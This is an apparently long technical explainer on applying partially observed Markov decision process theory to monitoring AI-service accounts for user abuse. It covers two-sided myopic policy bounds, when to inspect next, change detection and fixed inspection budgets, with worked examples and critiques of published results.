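- **A1:** Some vector $g$ makes the adjusted costs $c_u+(I-\rho P(u))g$ rise with the harmfulness of the state, under every action $u$.
- **A2:** Some other vector $f$ makes the adjusted costs fall with the harmfulness of the state, under every action.
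- **A3:** The transition and observation matrices are TP2 for every action.
- **A4:** From the same starting belief, and after the same observation, a higher-numbered action leaves a belief that dominates in the MLR order.
- **A5:** A higher-numbered action shifts the observations towards higher scores, in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance.

The proof uses A4 as stated here. This version holds exactly when certain matrices, built from products of transition and observation probabilities, are copositive, meaning that $b'\Gamma b\ge 0$ for every belief $b$. Checking copositivity is NP-complete in general, so the formal version of A4 requires every entry of these matrices to be at least zero, which is stricter but easier to check.

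In the account example, the observation probabilities are the same under both actions, which leaves twelve numbers to check. One of them is about −0.04, so the formal A4 fails. The theorem's conclusion still holds, because the negative term is too small to outweigh the positive ones and the matrices are therefore still copositive. If an operator's model fails the quick test, it is worth trying the exact one, which is easy with three states.

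Krishnamurthy and Pareek print the inequality in A5 the wrong way round, and their first numerical example violates it as printed.

A3 may be stronger than necessary. In the 2017 notes, Krishnamurthy conjectures from numerical experiments that the optimal cost is monotone even when the observation matrix is not TP2. A proof would help with the disguised abusers but would not be enough by itself, because the policy bound also relies on higher scores leading to worse beliefs.

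### Why the theorem does not cover pure inspection

The theorem cannot help choose between two inspections that do not affect the account. An exercise in *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement* (2016) asks the reader to prove that, when only the observation probabilities can differ between actions, A4 and A5 both hold only if those probabilities are identical.

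This is because the belief the monitor expects to hold after an inspection, before seeing the evidence, equals the belief it would hold without the inspection. Both modes must therefore produce the same average belief. If one mode gave a worse belief after every outcome and also produced the worse outcomes more often, its average would be higher than the other's.

In the earlier example of a skim and a full review, the belief after each outcome is at least as high with the skim, but from a starting belief of 0.5, the skim flags only 40% of interactions while the full review flags 50%. For such choices, an operator has to rely on Blackwell dominance, which gives a one-sided bound.

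An inspection that also triggers a restriction is a harder case. The restriction lowers the chance of harm, as A4 requires of action 1, but a flag from an accurate inspector is stronger evidence of harm than one from the screening detector. With two states and the same two outcomes under both actions, A4 holds after a flag only if the restriction lowers the odds of harm by at least the factor by which the stronger evidence raises them.

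### Changing the costs without changing the optimal policy

The adjusted costs in A1 and A2 are what allow one theorem to produce two bounds. For state $i$ and action $u$, the adjusted cost is

$$C(i,u)=c(i,u)+g(i)-\rho\sum_j P_{ij}(u)\,g(j).$$

The adjustment adds $g$ for the state at the start of each period and subtracts the discounted, expected $g$ for the state at the start of the next. Over an infinite horizon, each subtraction cancels the next period's addition, leaving only the first addition. From a starting belief $b$, this raises every policy's total cost by the same amount, $g'b$, so the optimal policy stays the same. A greedy rule counts only one period's cost, so nothing cancels and its choices can change.

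Suppose each period of suspicious behaviour costs 1, each period of abuse costs 4, a restriction costs 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. As in the five-period example, a restriction cannot prevent harm in the current period. With the original costs, restricting costs more than not restricting in every state, so the greedy rule never restricts.

Now let $g=(0,-1.48,-5.07)$. The greedy rule then includes a penalty of 1.48 if the account is suspicious in the next period and 5.07 if it is abusive, both discounted by 0.9. The vector $f=(0,-4.78,-12.20)$ works the same way with larger penalties.

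| Costs | Action | Benign | Suspicious | Abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Restrict | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Original | Let pass | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Adjusted with $g$ | Restrict | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Adjusted with $g$ | Let pass | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.46 |
| Adjusted with $f$ | Restrict | 1.25 | −1.16 | −4.04 |
| Adjusted with $f$ | Let pass | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

With $g$, the adjusted costs never fall as the state gets worse. Under A3, the optimal adjusted cost then also rises as the belief gets worse. Letting the account pass makes high scores more likely (A5) and leaves a worse belief after each score (A4), so the future adjusted cost is at least as high after passing as after restricting. If restricting also has the lower immediate adjusted cost, it is optimal, which gives the upper bound.

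With $f$, the adjusted costs never rise as the state gets worse, so the future adjusted cost is no higher after passing. Passing is therefore optimal wherever its immediate adjusted cost is lower.

For a belief $(b_1,b_2,b_3)$, the optimal policy therefore restricts the account if $0.017b_2+1.375b_3>0.885b_1$ and lets it pass if $0.685b_1>1.723b_2+4.607b_3$. It lets Account A pass, along with every account that is at least 87.1% likely to be benign. It restricts an account with probabilities 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. Account B meets neither condition, so the bounds do not determine the optimal action for it.

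In this example, the prices are how much more a suspicious or abusive account would cost than a benign one over its whole future. If the monitor restricted the account in every period, the difference would be 1.48 for a suspicious account and 5.07 for an abusive one. If the monitor never restricted it, the differences would be 4.78 and 12.20. The upper-bound rule therefore restricts the account when a low estimate of the preventable harm justifies the cost, and the lower-bound rule lets it pass when even a high estimate does not.

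The cancellation works only with an infinite horizon. If the model ends after a fixed number of periods, nothing cancels the last subtraction, and its size depends on the policy. An operator who plans to the end of a quarter therefore cannot reuse the two inequalities as they stand.

### Choosing the vectors

Many vectors satisfy A1, and some give better bounds than others. In the account example, the original costs already rise with harm, so $g=0$ qualifies, but the greedy rule it gives never restricts and the upper bound is uninformative. Krishnamurthy and Pareek choose the vectors by linear programming, a fast, standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. They can do this because A1 and A2 are lists of linear inequalities, one for each action and each pair of neighbouring states. The account example has four inequalities for $g$ and four for $f$.

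With two actions, the upper bound improves as the entries of $(P(2)-P(1))g$ get smaller. The algorithm solves one linear program per state to find the smallest possible value of each entry, then looks for a single $g$ that achieves all these minimums at once. If such a $g$ exists, it gives the largest region in which the upper bound determines the optimal action. If not, the algorithm stops without a solution, although any $g$ that satisfies A1 still gives a valid bound. The search for $f$ works the same way.

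With more than two actions, Krishnamurthy and Pareek could not show that one pair of vectors is best everywhere, so they choose new vectors for each belief as it arises. A linear program first tests whether any permitted $g$ would make the greedy rule choose action 1 at that belief. If none would, another program tests action 2, and so on. The first action that passes is the tightest upper bound. A similar search finds the lower bound.

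These calculations don't use the observation probabilities, so an operator can replace the detector without recomputing the bounds, as long as the assumptions still hold. However, a better detector doesn't shrink the undecided region.

### How often the bounds agree

Krishnamurthy and Pareek measured the share of possible beliefs at which their upper and lower bounds agree. Their first test has three states and a choice between a noisy observation now and a better one after a delay. The second has ten states and two actions, and the third has eight states and eight actions.

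| Test | Agreement, discount 0.4 | Agreement, discount 0.9 | Loss limit, discount 0.4 | Loss limit, discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state sampling | 95.3% | 84.1% | 16.6% | 3.2% |
| Ten states, discrete observations | 64.3% | 29.6% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| Ten states, Gaussian observations | 64.3% | 29.6% | 454.3% | 52.2% |
| Eight states, eight actions | 61.4% | 31.8% | 10.1% | 1.4% |

The bounds agree less often when future costs carry more weight. In the account example, too, agreement falls from 96% at a discount factor of 0.4 to 65% at 0.9. A realistic discount factor for a monitor that decides every day or every session would be even closer to one.

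These shares count all beliefs equally, which makes them a poor guide to a population of mostly benign accounts. At a discount factor of 0.9, the bounds in the account example agree on restricting for 62% of beliefs and on passing for 4%. But that 4% covers every account that is at least 87.1% likely to be benign, which would be nearly all accounts on most services. An operator should measure how often the bounds agree on the beliefs its own traffic produces.

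The loss limits in the table apply to starting beliefs outside the agreed region. They cap the loss from acting arbitrarily where the bounds disagree, relative to the optimistic floor described earlier. That floor assumes that the monitor takes the action with the lowest cost in the true state at every undecided belief, which no real monitor could do without knowing the state. The limits do not measure the loss of either greedy rule.

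The 454% figure cannot be right for the costs that Krishnamurthy and Pareek list. Their appendix gives one set of costs for the ten-state test, all between 0.43 and 0.77 per period. A policy that always incurred the highest of these would cost only 78% more than one that always incurred the lowest. Either the Gaussian test used other costs or the calculation contains an error.

A fourth test has a similar problem. It varies the transition probabilities of a three-state model. All costs in the model lie between 1 and 1.2, so no loss can exceed 20%, but the table lists a worst case of 24% at a discount factor of 0.9. The agreement shares do not depend on these simulations, so they are the more reliable part of the results.

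### Rewards for reducing uncertainty

The costs in these tests depend only on the hidden state and the action, and leave out penalties for uncertainty like the squared error used earlier. Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues (2016), in *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs*, extended the two-sided bounds to rewards of the form

$$R(b,a)=\sum_s r(s,a)\,b(s)-w_a f(b),$$

where $r$ is an ordinary reward, $f$ measures uncertainty and $w_a$ is its weight under action $a$. As before, they add a linear term that leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and look for one version in which the reward rises with the MLR order and another in which it falls.

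The linear term has to outweigh the slope of $f$ at every belief. Shannon entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, becomes infinitely steep as the probability of a state approaches zero, so no linear term can outweigh its slope there. With entropy, the method therefore works only for beliefs that give every state some minimum probability. This is awkward for monitoring because most accounts are almost certainly benign.

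Lauri and colleagues therefore prefer Rényi quadratic entropy, $-\log\sum_s b(s)^2$, whose slope is bounded. They give a bound of $2w_a$, which is correct for two states but too small for more. For example, at the belief (0.7, 0, 0.3), the reward changes at a rate of $2.4w_a$ as probability moves from the first state to the second. The correct bound for $S$ states is $w_a(1+\sqrt{S-1})$.

The test case for the bounds is a robot tracking a target that may become dangerous. The robot chooses how much priority to give to tracking, and lower priority makes dangerous states more likely. The sensor is equally accurate at every priority. The actions therefore differ in how they affect the target and not in how much they reveal, as the impossibility result requires, even though the paper is about gathering information.

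The bounds also speed up a search for the optimal action. A planner can look a fixed number of decisions ahead by building a tree of the beliefs that might follow each action and observation. Lauri and colleagues' branch-and-bound algorithm follows only the actions between the lower and upper bounds at each belief, so it follows a single action where the bounds agree.

With eight states, eight observations and three actions, the full tree for six decisions contains about 199 million beliefs. The bounds removed 58.8% of the tree on average, leaving about 82 million beliefs. For two decisions, they removed 26.3%. The algorithm was faster than an exhaustive search for three or more decisions.

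This search still gives only a weak guarantee where the bounds disagree at the starting belief. The worst-case error shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^d$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $d$ is the number of decisions the search looks ahead. The test used a discount factor of 0.99, so looking six decisions ahead reduces this error by only about 6% ($0.99^6 \approx 0.94$).

In larger tests with 4 to 256 states, 4 to 64 actions and no uncertainty penalty, the bounds ruled out an average of 48% to 95% of the actions. In the case with 256 states and 64 actions, Lauri and colleagues could not find a vector that met the conditions.

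They say the main drawback is that states and actions need a natural order. Abuse of an AI service may not have one, since an account that runs scams is not obviously better or worse than one that writes malware. *Monotonicity properties for two-action partially observable Markov decision processes* (Miehling and Teneketzis, 2020) generalises the MLR order to two-action problems whose states are only partially ordered. Under this generalised order, both kinds of account could rank above a benign one without being ranked against each other.

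## How long may a monitor wait before looking again?

So far the monitor has chosen an action in every period. An operator that uses a large model or a person to review accounts also has to decide when to review each account next. A longer interval means fewer reviews, but an account that turns abusive can go unnoticed for longer.

Deciding how long a monitor may wait before looking again is a version of quickest change detection. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes the standard problem, in which the distribution of a series of observations changes at some point and the monitor tries to detect the change as quickly as possible without too many false alarms. The standard monitor gets an observation every period without penalty. *How to Schedule Measurements of a Noisy Markov Chain in Decision Making?* (Krishnamurthy, 2013) adds a penalty for each observation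 and lets the decision maker choose when to take the next one. The theory is about noisy Markov chains in general, and no published study has tested it on accounts of an AI service.

### An account that turns at an unknown time

Suppose an account starts out benign. In each period it turns abusive with probability $\lambda$ and then stays abusive until the operator acts. At each look, the monitor gets a noisy reading and updates its belief. It then either raises an alarm, which ends the decision problem, or chooses from a fixed list the number of periods $D$ until the next look. It learns nothing between looks, so an operator with screening scores for every session has more evidence than this model allows.

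Let $t^*$ be the period in which the account turns, $\tau$ the period of the alarm and $n$ the number of looks. The monitor minimises

$$J=d\,E\big[(\tau-t^*)^+\big]+f\,P(\tau<t^*)+m\,E[n].$$

The first term adds $d$ for every period of abuse before the alarm, the second adds $f$ for a false alarm, and the third adds $m$ for each look.

One of Krishnamurthy's numerical examples has $\lambda=0.1$, $d=0.4$, $f=17$ and $m=1$, with 1, 3, 5 or 10 periods between looks. A false alarm is therefore penalized as much as 42.5 periods of undetected abuse. Readings are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean that drops from 2 to 1 at the change. A single look is unreliable, since a monitor that classified an account by whether one reading fell above or below 1.5 would be wrong 31% of the time.

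Let $q$ be the probability that the account is still benign, so the belief in harm is $1-q$. The objective is easier to work with after a small rearrangement. Each benign period has a 10% chance of being the last, so the expected number of benign periods before the alarm is ten times the probability that the account turns before the alarm. The delay is the total time minus those benign periods, which gives

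$$J=0.4\,E[\tau]+E[n]+21\,P(\tau<t^*)-4q.$$

The monitor can therefore treat every period as a loss of 0.4, whether or not the account has turned, and a false alarm as a loss of 21. The 21 includes an extra 4 because a benign account takes ten periods on average to turn, at 0.4 per period.

### Looking more often as suspicion grows

Krishnamurthy's main theorem for two states is that the optimal interval never gets longer as the belief in harm rises. A few thresholds on that belief therefore define the whole policy. The monitor waits the longest interval when the belief is below the first threshold, the next longest when it is between the first and second, and so on until it raises the alarm. An operator would only have to find those thresholds, for instance by simulation, rather than an action for every belief. The stated conditions are mild. The cost of a look must not depend on the state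 or the interval, and higher readings must always be stronger evidence for the same state, as they are when readings are normally distributed.

An early look at an account that is almost certainly benign will probably confirm the monitor's current estimate, so the monitor can wait longer. It should look sooner when abuse is likely, because each further period of delay can allow more harm and the next reading may settle whether to raise the alarm.

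Adapting the interval over time can also greatly reduce the long-run error rate. Assaf (1997), in *Estimating the state of a noisy continuous time Markov chain*, found this for a system that switches between two states at equal rates, under a limit on the average sampling rate.

However, the theorem is not true for every list of intervals. Suppose the looks are useless, so that readings have the same distribution in both states. This satisfies the theorem's conditions. Keep $\lambda$, $d$ and $f$ as before, let each look cost 0.1, and allow intervals of 4 or 6 periods. The monitor can only decide how long to wait in total before raising the alarm, and the rearranged objective gives the cost of each plan:

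| Total wait | Intervals | Cost at a 55% belief in harm | Cost at a 65% belief in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6.10 | 5.12 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.72 | **5.01** |
| 8 | 4, then 4 | **5.67** | 5.16 |
| 10 | 4 and 6, in either order | 5.70 | 5.36 |

The optimal policy waits 4 periods before looking again when suspicion is at 55%, and 6 periods when it is at 65%, so the wait gets longer as suspicion grows. Slightly informative looks would change the losses only slightly, so this reversal does not depend on the looks being completely useless.

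The proof requires the advantage of a short interval over a long one to grow steadily with the belief in harm. It infers this from the concavity of the value function, but concavity does not guarantee it. In the counterexample, the reversal occurs because the list of intervals has gaps. A total wait of 8 is possible only as two short intervals, while a wait of 6 is a single long one. If the operator could choose any whole number of periods up to a maximum, this particular reversal would disappear.

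The threshold pattern may still be common. Krishnamurthy computed the optimal policy for the example with normal readings on a grid of 1,000 beliefs, and under that policy the interval shortens as the belief in harm rises. An operator should check whether the pattern holds for its own costs and intervals.

### Why the plain greedy rule always looks at once

The plain greedy rule picks the interval with the lowest immediate cost, which is the price of the look plus the expected cost of abuse until then. If the account is benign with probability $q$ now, it is still benign $t$ periods later with probability $0.9^t q$. The immediate cost of an interval $D$ is therefore

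$$C(q,D)=1+0.4\sum_{t=0}^{D-1}\big(1-0.9^t q\big)=1+0.4D-4q\,(1-0.9^D).$$

This always increases with $D$. The next look contributes 1 however far away it is, and a longer wait can only add abuse. The greedy rule therefore chooses the shortest interval at every belief, even for an account that is known to be benign. It does not account for the later looks that a longer interval would avoid.

Krishnamurthy proves that the plain greedy interval is a lower bound on the optimal one if costs are higher in states further from the one the monitor is trying to detect. The theorem doesn't apply here because delay costs have the opposite pattern: waiting is costly only after the account has turned. Even if it did apply, it would show only that the optimal interval is no shorter than the shortest one on the list, which is true of every interval on the list.

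The plain costs are more useful for deciding when to stop. Later costs are never negative, so continuing costs at least its immediate cost, $C(q,D)$. An alarm costs $17q$, so raising one is optimal whenever $17q$ is below $C(q,D)$ for every interval $D$. The one-period interval gives the strictest condition, $17q<1.4-0.4q$, or $q<0.080$. The belief in harm is $1-q$, so the optimal policy raises an alarm whenever that belief is above 0.920.

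### A greedy rule that sets a maximum interval

Changing the costs in the same way as we did earlier to get upper and lower bounds gives a much better greedy rule. Krishnamurthy adds a term that leaves the optimal policy unchanged and makes the costs fall with distance from the abusive state. When the constant in this term takes its smallest permitted value, using the greedy rule amounts to assuming that the monitor will raise an alarm at the next look, whatever the reading.

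An alarm now has an expected cost of $17q$. After $D$ periods it has an expected cost of $17\times 0.9^D q$, because the account is less likely to be benign by then. Waiting therefore reduces the expected cost of a false alarm by $17q\,(1-0.9^D)$. Subtracting this from the immediate cost gives the transformed cost:

$$\bar C(q,D)=1+0.4D-21q\,(1-0.9^D).$$

For other parameters, it is $m+dD-(f+d/\lambda)\,q\,\big(1-(1-\lambda)^D\big)$. The four intervals in the example have these costs:

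| Interval | Transformed cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1.4-2.100q$ |
| 3 | $2.2-5.691q$ |
| 5 | $3.0-8.600q$ |
| 10 | $5.0-13.678q$ |

Intervals of 10 and 5 have equal costs at $q=2.0/5.078=0.394$, intervals of 5 and 3 at $q=0.8/2.909=0.275$, and intervals of 3 and 1 at $q=0.8/3.591=0.223$. Together with the alarm test, these give the following limits:

| Belief in harm | What the optimal policy can do |
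|---|---|
| Below 0.606 | Wait at most 10 periods |
| 0.606 to 0.725 | Wait at most 5 periods |
| 0.725 to 0.777 | Wait at most 3 periods |
| 0.777 to 0.920 | Wait 1 period or raise an alarm |
| Above 0.920 | Raise an alarm |

An alarm is also possible in the second and third rows, but it is never optimal at a belief below 0.651. At those beliefs the transformed cost of a five-period interval is negative, which means waiting five periods and then raising an alarm has a lower cost than raising one now.

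Suppose the monitor does not inspect a benign account for ten periods. Its belief in harm rises to 65% before it looks again. A reading of 2, the average for a benign account, lowers that belief to 53%, and the monitor may wait another ten periods. A reading of 1 raises it to 75%, and the monitor must look again within three periods unless it raises an alarm.

With two states, it is not hard to prove that the optimal interval never exceeds the greedy one. The greedy rule assumes an alarm at the next look, but the real monitor can decide against it after seeing the reading. Let $x$ be the probability that the account is still benign just before that look, and let $\psi(x)$ be the optimal expected cost from then on. The freedom to decide is worth

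$$s(x)=17x-\psi(x).$$

This value never falls as $x$ rises, and it is never negative because the monitor can still choose to raise the alarm anyway. The function $\psi$ is concave, by the same argument about information as before. Because it also starts at zero and never exceeds $17x$, its slope never exceeds 17.

The true cost of an interval is the greedy rule's cost minus $s(x)$, apart from a term that is the same for every interval. A longer interval makes $x$ smaller, which reduces $s(x)$. Because the greedy rule leaves out $s(x)$, its error always favours waiting. If it chooses a short interval over a longer one, the optimal policy does too.

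The argument doesn't depend on how good the detector is. Krishnamurthy's version assumes ordered readings, but with two states the limit holds for any detector. The limit also holds in the counterexample to the threshold theorem, where the greedy interval is 6 periods at both beliefs and the optimal intervals are 4 and 6.

When the belief in harm for an account is below 0.606, the limit equals the longest interval on the list, so it rules nothing out. If the operator could choose any whole number of periods, the limit for an account known to be benign would be 16, but with perfect looks the best interval would be only 6. The gap arises because the greedy rule assigns no value to a look that clears the account.

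### Accounts that turn in stages

A constant probability of turning is a strong assumption. A stolen account might pass from the thief to a buyer before anyone misuses it, so its risk would depend on how long ago it was stolen. Krishnamurthy represents this with several hidden states before the abusive one. A modeller can approximate any distribution of the time until abuse by adding enough of these states.

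The greedy limit also holds for these models under further conditions. Waiting longer must leave a belief that is at least as bad in the likelihood ratio order, and both the transition and the observation probabilities must be totally positive, as in the earlier two-sided theorem. The constant in the transformed costs must also meet a condition that an operator can check directly from the transition matrix.

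In Krishnamurthy's three-state example, an account in the first stage has a 30% chance per period of becoming abusive, a 40% chance of moving to the second stage and a 30% chance of staying put. In the second stage, it has a 70% chance per period of becoming abusive. A false alarm costs 10, the other costs are as before, and the monitor can choose intervals of 1, 2, 4 or 5 periods. Under the greedy rule, the monitor may then wait at most five periods if it knows the account is in the first stage and at most four if it knows the account is in the second.

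No threshold theorem supports a simple policy here. Krishnamurthy's 2015 tutorial describes as open the general problem of finding conditions for a threshold pattern with more than two states. The beliefs then no longer lie on a line, so even stating the thresholds is harder.

### Putting the optimal cost between two numbers

Like other policy bounds, the limit on the interval does not determine how large the greedy rule's loss is, so the operator also needs upper and lower bounds on the optimal cost.

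Simulating the greedy rule gives an upper bound on the best policy's average cost. Each run draws a turning time, generates a reading at every look, applies the limits in the table and adds up the costs. The operator then averages the totals over many runs.

Any other policy also gives a ceiling, and some can be calculated by hand. Starting with an account known to be benign, the monitor could wait ten periods and raise an alarm whatever the reading, for an expected cost of 8.32. Raising the alarm then only if the reading is below 1.57, and otherwise waiting another ten periods and raising it regardless, lowers the expected cost to 7.23. If a simulation of the greedy rule gives a higher figure, 7.23 is still the better ceiling.

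To get a lower bound on the optimal cost, the operator can assume that every look reveals the true state. Krishnamurthy's tutorial proves that if one detector Blackwell-dominates another, its optimal cost is never higher, and a perfect detector dominates all others.

With perfect looks, the monitor never raises a false alarm. It returns at a fixed interval until it finds abuse. If $V$ is the cost from a look that shows a benign account, then $V=C(1,D)+0.9^D V$, and so

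$$V=\frac{1+0.4D}{1-0.9^D}-4.$$

| Interval | Expected cost with perfect looks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 |
| 3 | 4.12 |
| 5 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 3.68 |

The optimal cost for a benign account in the example with normal readings is therefore between 3.33 and 7.23. Most of this wide range probably comes from the floor, since the real looks are far from perfect. A floor based on a detector only somewhat better than the real one would be higher, but the operator would then have to solve another problem with noisy looks.

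The floor can also improve the alarm test. The original test set all costs after the next look to zero, but an account that is still benign at that look will cost at least another 3.33. Including this amount lowers the belief above which an alarm is certainly optimal from 0.920 to 0.903.

### When accounts rarely turn

A 10% chance of turning abusive in each period is far too high for most services. But if we use the 0.5% chance per session from the earlier account example and leave the other numbers unchanged, the optimal policy absurdly raises an alarm immediately on an account that is certainly benign.

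This is because abuse is now so rare that the monitor would need many looks to find any, and each look adds to its loss. Even with perfect looks at the longest interval, ten sessions, watching the account until it turned abusive would bring an average loss of 22.3. A false alarm brings a loss of 17 but ends the problem, so there are no later looks to add to it. Waiting ten sessions before raising the alarm on a benign account is slightly worse, with a total loss of 17.3 even if looks are perfect.

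Longer intervals are one remedy. If the monitor can wait any whole number of sessions, the greedy rule allows a wait of up to 39 for an account known to be benign. Waiting 39 sessions and then raising an alarm has a cost of 16.4, compared with 17 for accusing the account immediately, so watching is now better. With perfect looks at the best interval, the cost would be 13.1. The optimal cost therefore lies between 13.1 and 16.4, and finding these bounds requires no simulation.

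The false-alarm cost $f$ should include future monitoring as well as the harm to the customer, because an operator that wrongly suspends a customer will usually restore the account and must then monitor it again. With this correction, a false alarm on a benign account always costs more than continuing to watch it, which removes the recommendation to accuse innocent users. The greedy limit remains valid with the higher $f$, but it allows longer intervals.

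## What changes when the budget is a fixed limit and not a price per inspection?

In the last section, each inspection had a price, and the monitor could inspect as often as it liked if it accepted the loss. An operator with ten reviewers has a fixed limit instead, because the reviewers can read only so many transcripts a week, however worthwhile another one might be.

An inspection budget can take three forms. A price adds a fixed amount to the loss for each inspection and sets no limit on their number. An average cap limits the expected number of inspections, for example to 2% of sessions, so a busy week may go over if quiet weeks make up for it. A hard total, such as 500 reviews this quarter, cannot be exceeded. The policy bounds in the earlier sections all apply to problems with a price.

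### Turning an average cap into a price

Suppose an operator wants the policy $\pi$ with the lowest expected harm $H(\pi)$ among those whose expected number of inspections $N(\pi)$ is at most $\beta$. The standard method replaces the cap with a price $m$ per inspection, called a Lagrange multiplier, and minimises $H(\pi)+mN(\pi)$.

If a policy $\pi^*$ minimises this sum and makes exactly $\beta$ inspections on average, it also solves the capped problem. For any policy $\pi$ within the cap,

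$$H(\pi)\;\ge\;H(\pi^*)+m\big(\beta-N(\pi)\big)\;\ge\;H(\pi^*).$$

The first inequality holds because $\pi^*$ has the lowest sum, and the second because $\pi$ makes no more than $\beta$ inspections.

The price is hard to find because it must be the one at which the optimal policy uses up the cap. The operator therefore has to know how many inspections the optimal policy would make at each price, which usually means solving the hard problem of finding that policy at several prices. An operator with only a greedy rule can simulate it at different prices until it meets the cap, but the optimal policy would usually use up the cap at a different price.

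Sometimes no price produces a policy that uses exactly the budget unless the policy can randomize. Take the earlier five-period example with a 10% belief in abuse, and let the cap be half an inspection per account. An inspection in the first period prevents an expected 1.6 of harm, so the optimal policy inspects every such account if the price is below 1.6 and none if it is above. A policy without randomness therefore cannot inspect at all under this cap, and the expected harm stays at 2.0. If the monitor tosses a fair coin for each account and inspects on heads, the expected harm falls to 1.2.

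The coin toss is optimal. At a price of exactly 1.6, inspecting and passing have the same total cost, so every mixture of the two minimises that cost. The fair coin also uses exactly the permitted half inspection. An operator with a thousand identical accounts can get the same result by inspecting any 500 of them.

### Why a policy bound may not survive a cap

In the five-period example, when both policies face the same price per inspection, the optimal policy inspects whenever the one-period greedy rule does. This may not hold when both must make the same number of inspections.

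Suppose the operator has two accounts. Account A is more suspicious but will close after the next period, while account B will stay open for all five periods. Each period of abuse again adds 4 to the loss.

| Account | Belief in abuse | Periods of abuse an inspection can prevent | Gain counted by the one-period rule | Full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

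At a price of 1 per inspection, the one-period rule inspects only A and the optimal policy inspects both A and B, so the bound holds. If the budget instead allows only one inspection, the one-period rule still inspects A, but the optimal policy inspects B. Inspecting A prevents 1.2 units of harm, while inspecting B prevents 1.6.

When each inspection has a price, the optimal policy can correct the one-period greedy rule's caution by adding an inspection, but under a fixed limit it has to drop another one to make room. The greedy rule makes exactly one inspection when the price is between 0.4 and 1.2, while the optimal policy does so when the price is between 1.2 and 1.6, so no theorem that compares the two at a common price applies here. An operator with a fixed review team therefore can't assume that everything its greedy rule selects deserves a review.

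### A hard total makes the remaining budget part of the state

Under a fixed limit, the value of an inspection depends on how many are left. Suppose sessions arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 50% chance of harm. The monitor must inspect a session when it arrives or not at all. Inspecting a harmful session prevents a loss of 10, so an inspection is worth 1 or 5 in expectation.

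Spending an inspection now means not having it later. The table gives the expected value of keeping it, which acts as its price.

| Sessions still to come | Price with 1 inspection left | Price with 2 left | Price with 3 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The monitor should always inspect a session worth 5, but should inspect one worth 1 only when the price is below 1. With one session still to come, it should therefore inspect a session worth 1 if two inspections remain and skip it if only one remains, even though its belief is the same. With one inspection and three sessions, a greedy rule uses the inspection on the first session, for an expected gain of 3. The optimal policy waits for a better session if the first is worth 1, and its expected gain is 4.5.

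With a fixed limit, the policy must depend on the time left and the remaining budget as well as the belief. A budget of 500 reviews multiplies the number of states by 501. The proof based on Blackwell dominance also fails, because an inspection now changes the state by using up budget.

For a large service, an average cap can approximate a hard total well. If a policy inspects each of 10,000 accounts independently with probability 1%, it makes about 100 inspections, with a standard deviation of about 10. An operator that keeps 30 reviews in reserve will rarely run out. Setting a price per inspection also lets the operator analyse accounts one at a time even though they share reviewers, which is the idea behind the Whittle index. If all candidates are available at once, choosing among them under a hard total is a knapsack problem.

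### Skipping observations while the belief is low

The best-studied problem with a fixed limit in this area is change detection. In *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011) modified the standard problem of detecting a change at an unknown time by letting the monitor skip observations. They had battery-powered sensors in mind, and no published study has tested their method on AI accounts.

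As in the last section, an account turns abusive with probability $\lambda$ in each session, $t^*$ is the session in which it turns and $\tau$ is the session of the alarm. Let $n_0$ be the number of observations before the account turns. The monitor solves

$$\text{minimise } E\big[(\tau-t^*)^+\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\tau<t^*)\le\alpha,\qquad E[n_0]\le\beta.$$

The first constraint caps the probability of a false alarm, and the second caps observations of a benign account. Observations made after the account stops being benign don't count toward the second limit, because a monitor that needs more of them already has a longer delay.

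The proposed rule has an observation threshold and a higher alarm threshold:

1. The belief in abuse starts at zero.
2. While the belief $p$ is below the observation threshold, the monitor skips the next session. The belief still rises, to $p+\lambda(1-p)$, because the account may have turned.
3. Once the belief reaches the observation threshold, the monitor observes the next session and updates the belief with Bayes' rule.
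4. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the belief exceeds the alarm threshold.

Suppose accounts turn with probability 1% per session, the observation threshold is 20%, and readings are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean that rises from 0 to 0.75 when the account turns. The monitor skips the first 23 sessions. If the 24th gives a reading of 0, the average for a benign account, the belief falls to 17% and the monitor skips four more. A reading of −1 lowers the belief to 9%, and the monitor skips 13.

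This rule differs from the literal greedy rule, which would never observe, and it is not always optimal. Banerjee and Veeravalli replaced both caps with prices and solved the resulting Bellman equation numerically. For most of the parameters they tried, the optimal policy had the two-threshold form. In one exception, where the account turned with probability 70% per period, the optimal policy observed only at beliefs between 93.15% and 97.3%, skipped again above that range, and raised an alarm once the belief passed 98.6%. All the exceptions they found had a high probability of turning and almost no observations before the change.

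With caps, the operator can usually set the two thresholds separately, without finding a price. An alarm is raised only when the belief is above the alarm threshold, so a threshold of 99% keeps the false-alarm probability below 1%. In simulations with roughly that alarm threshold, raising the observation threshold from 10% to 70% left the false-alarm probability unchanged at 0.64%. The operator can therefore choose the observation threshold to meet the observation cap. If no threshold meets the cap exactly, the method uses the lowest one that stays within it and leaves some of the budget unused. Setting the thresholds separately is less reliable when the observation cap is very tight.

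### What asymptotic optimality guarantees

Banerjee and Veeravalli proved that the two-threshold rule is asymptotically optimal. For a fixed observation cap, the ratio of its average delay to the lowest possible delay approaches one as the permitted false-alarm probability $\alpha$ approaches zero. Both delays grow like

$$\frac{|\log\alpha|}{D+|\log(1-\lambda)|},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which an observation of an abusive account raises the log-odds of abuse. For the readings in the example, $D$ is 0.28.

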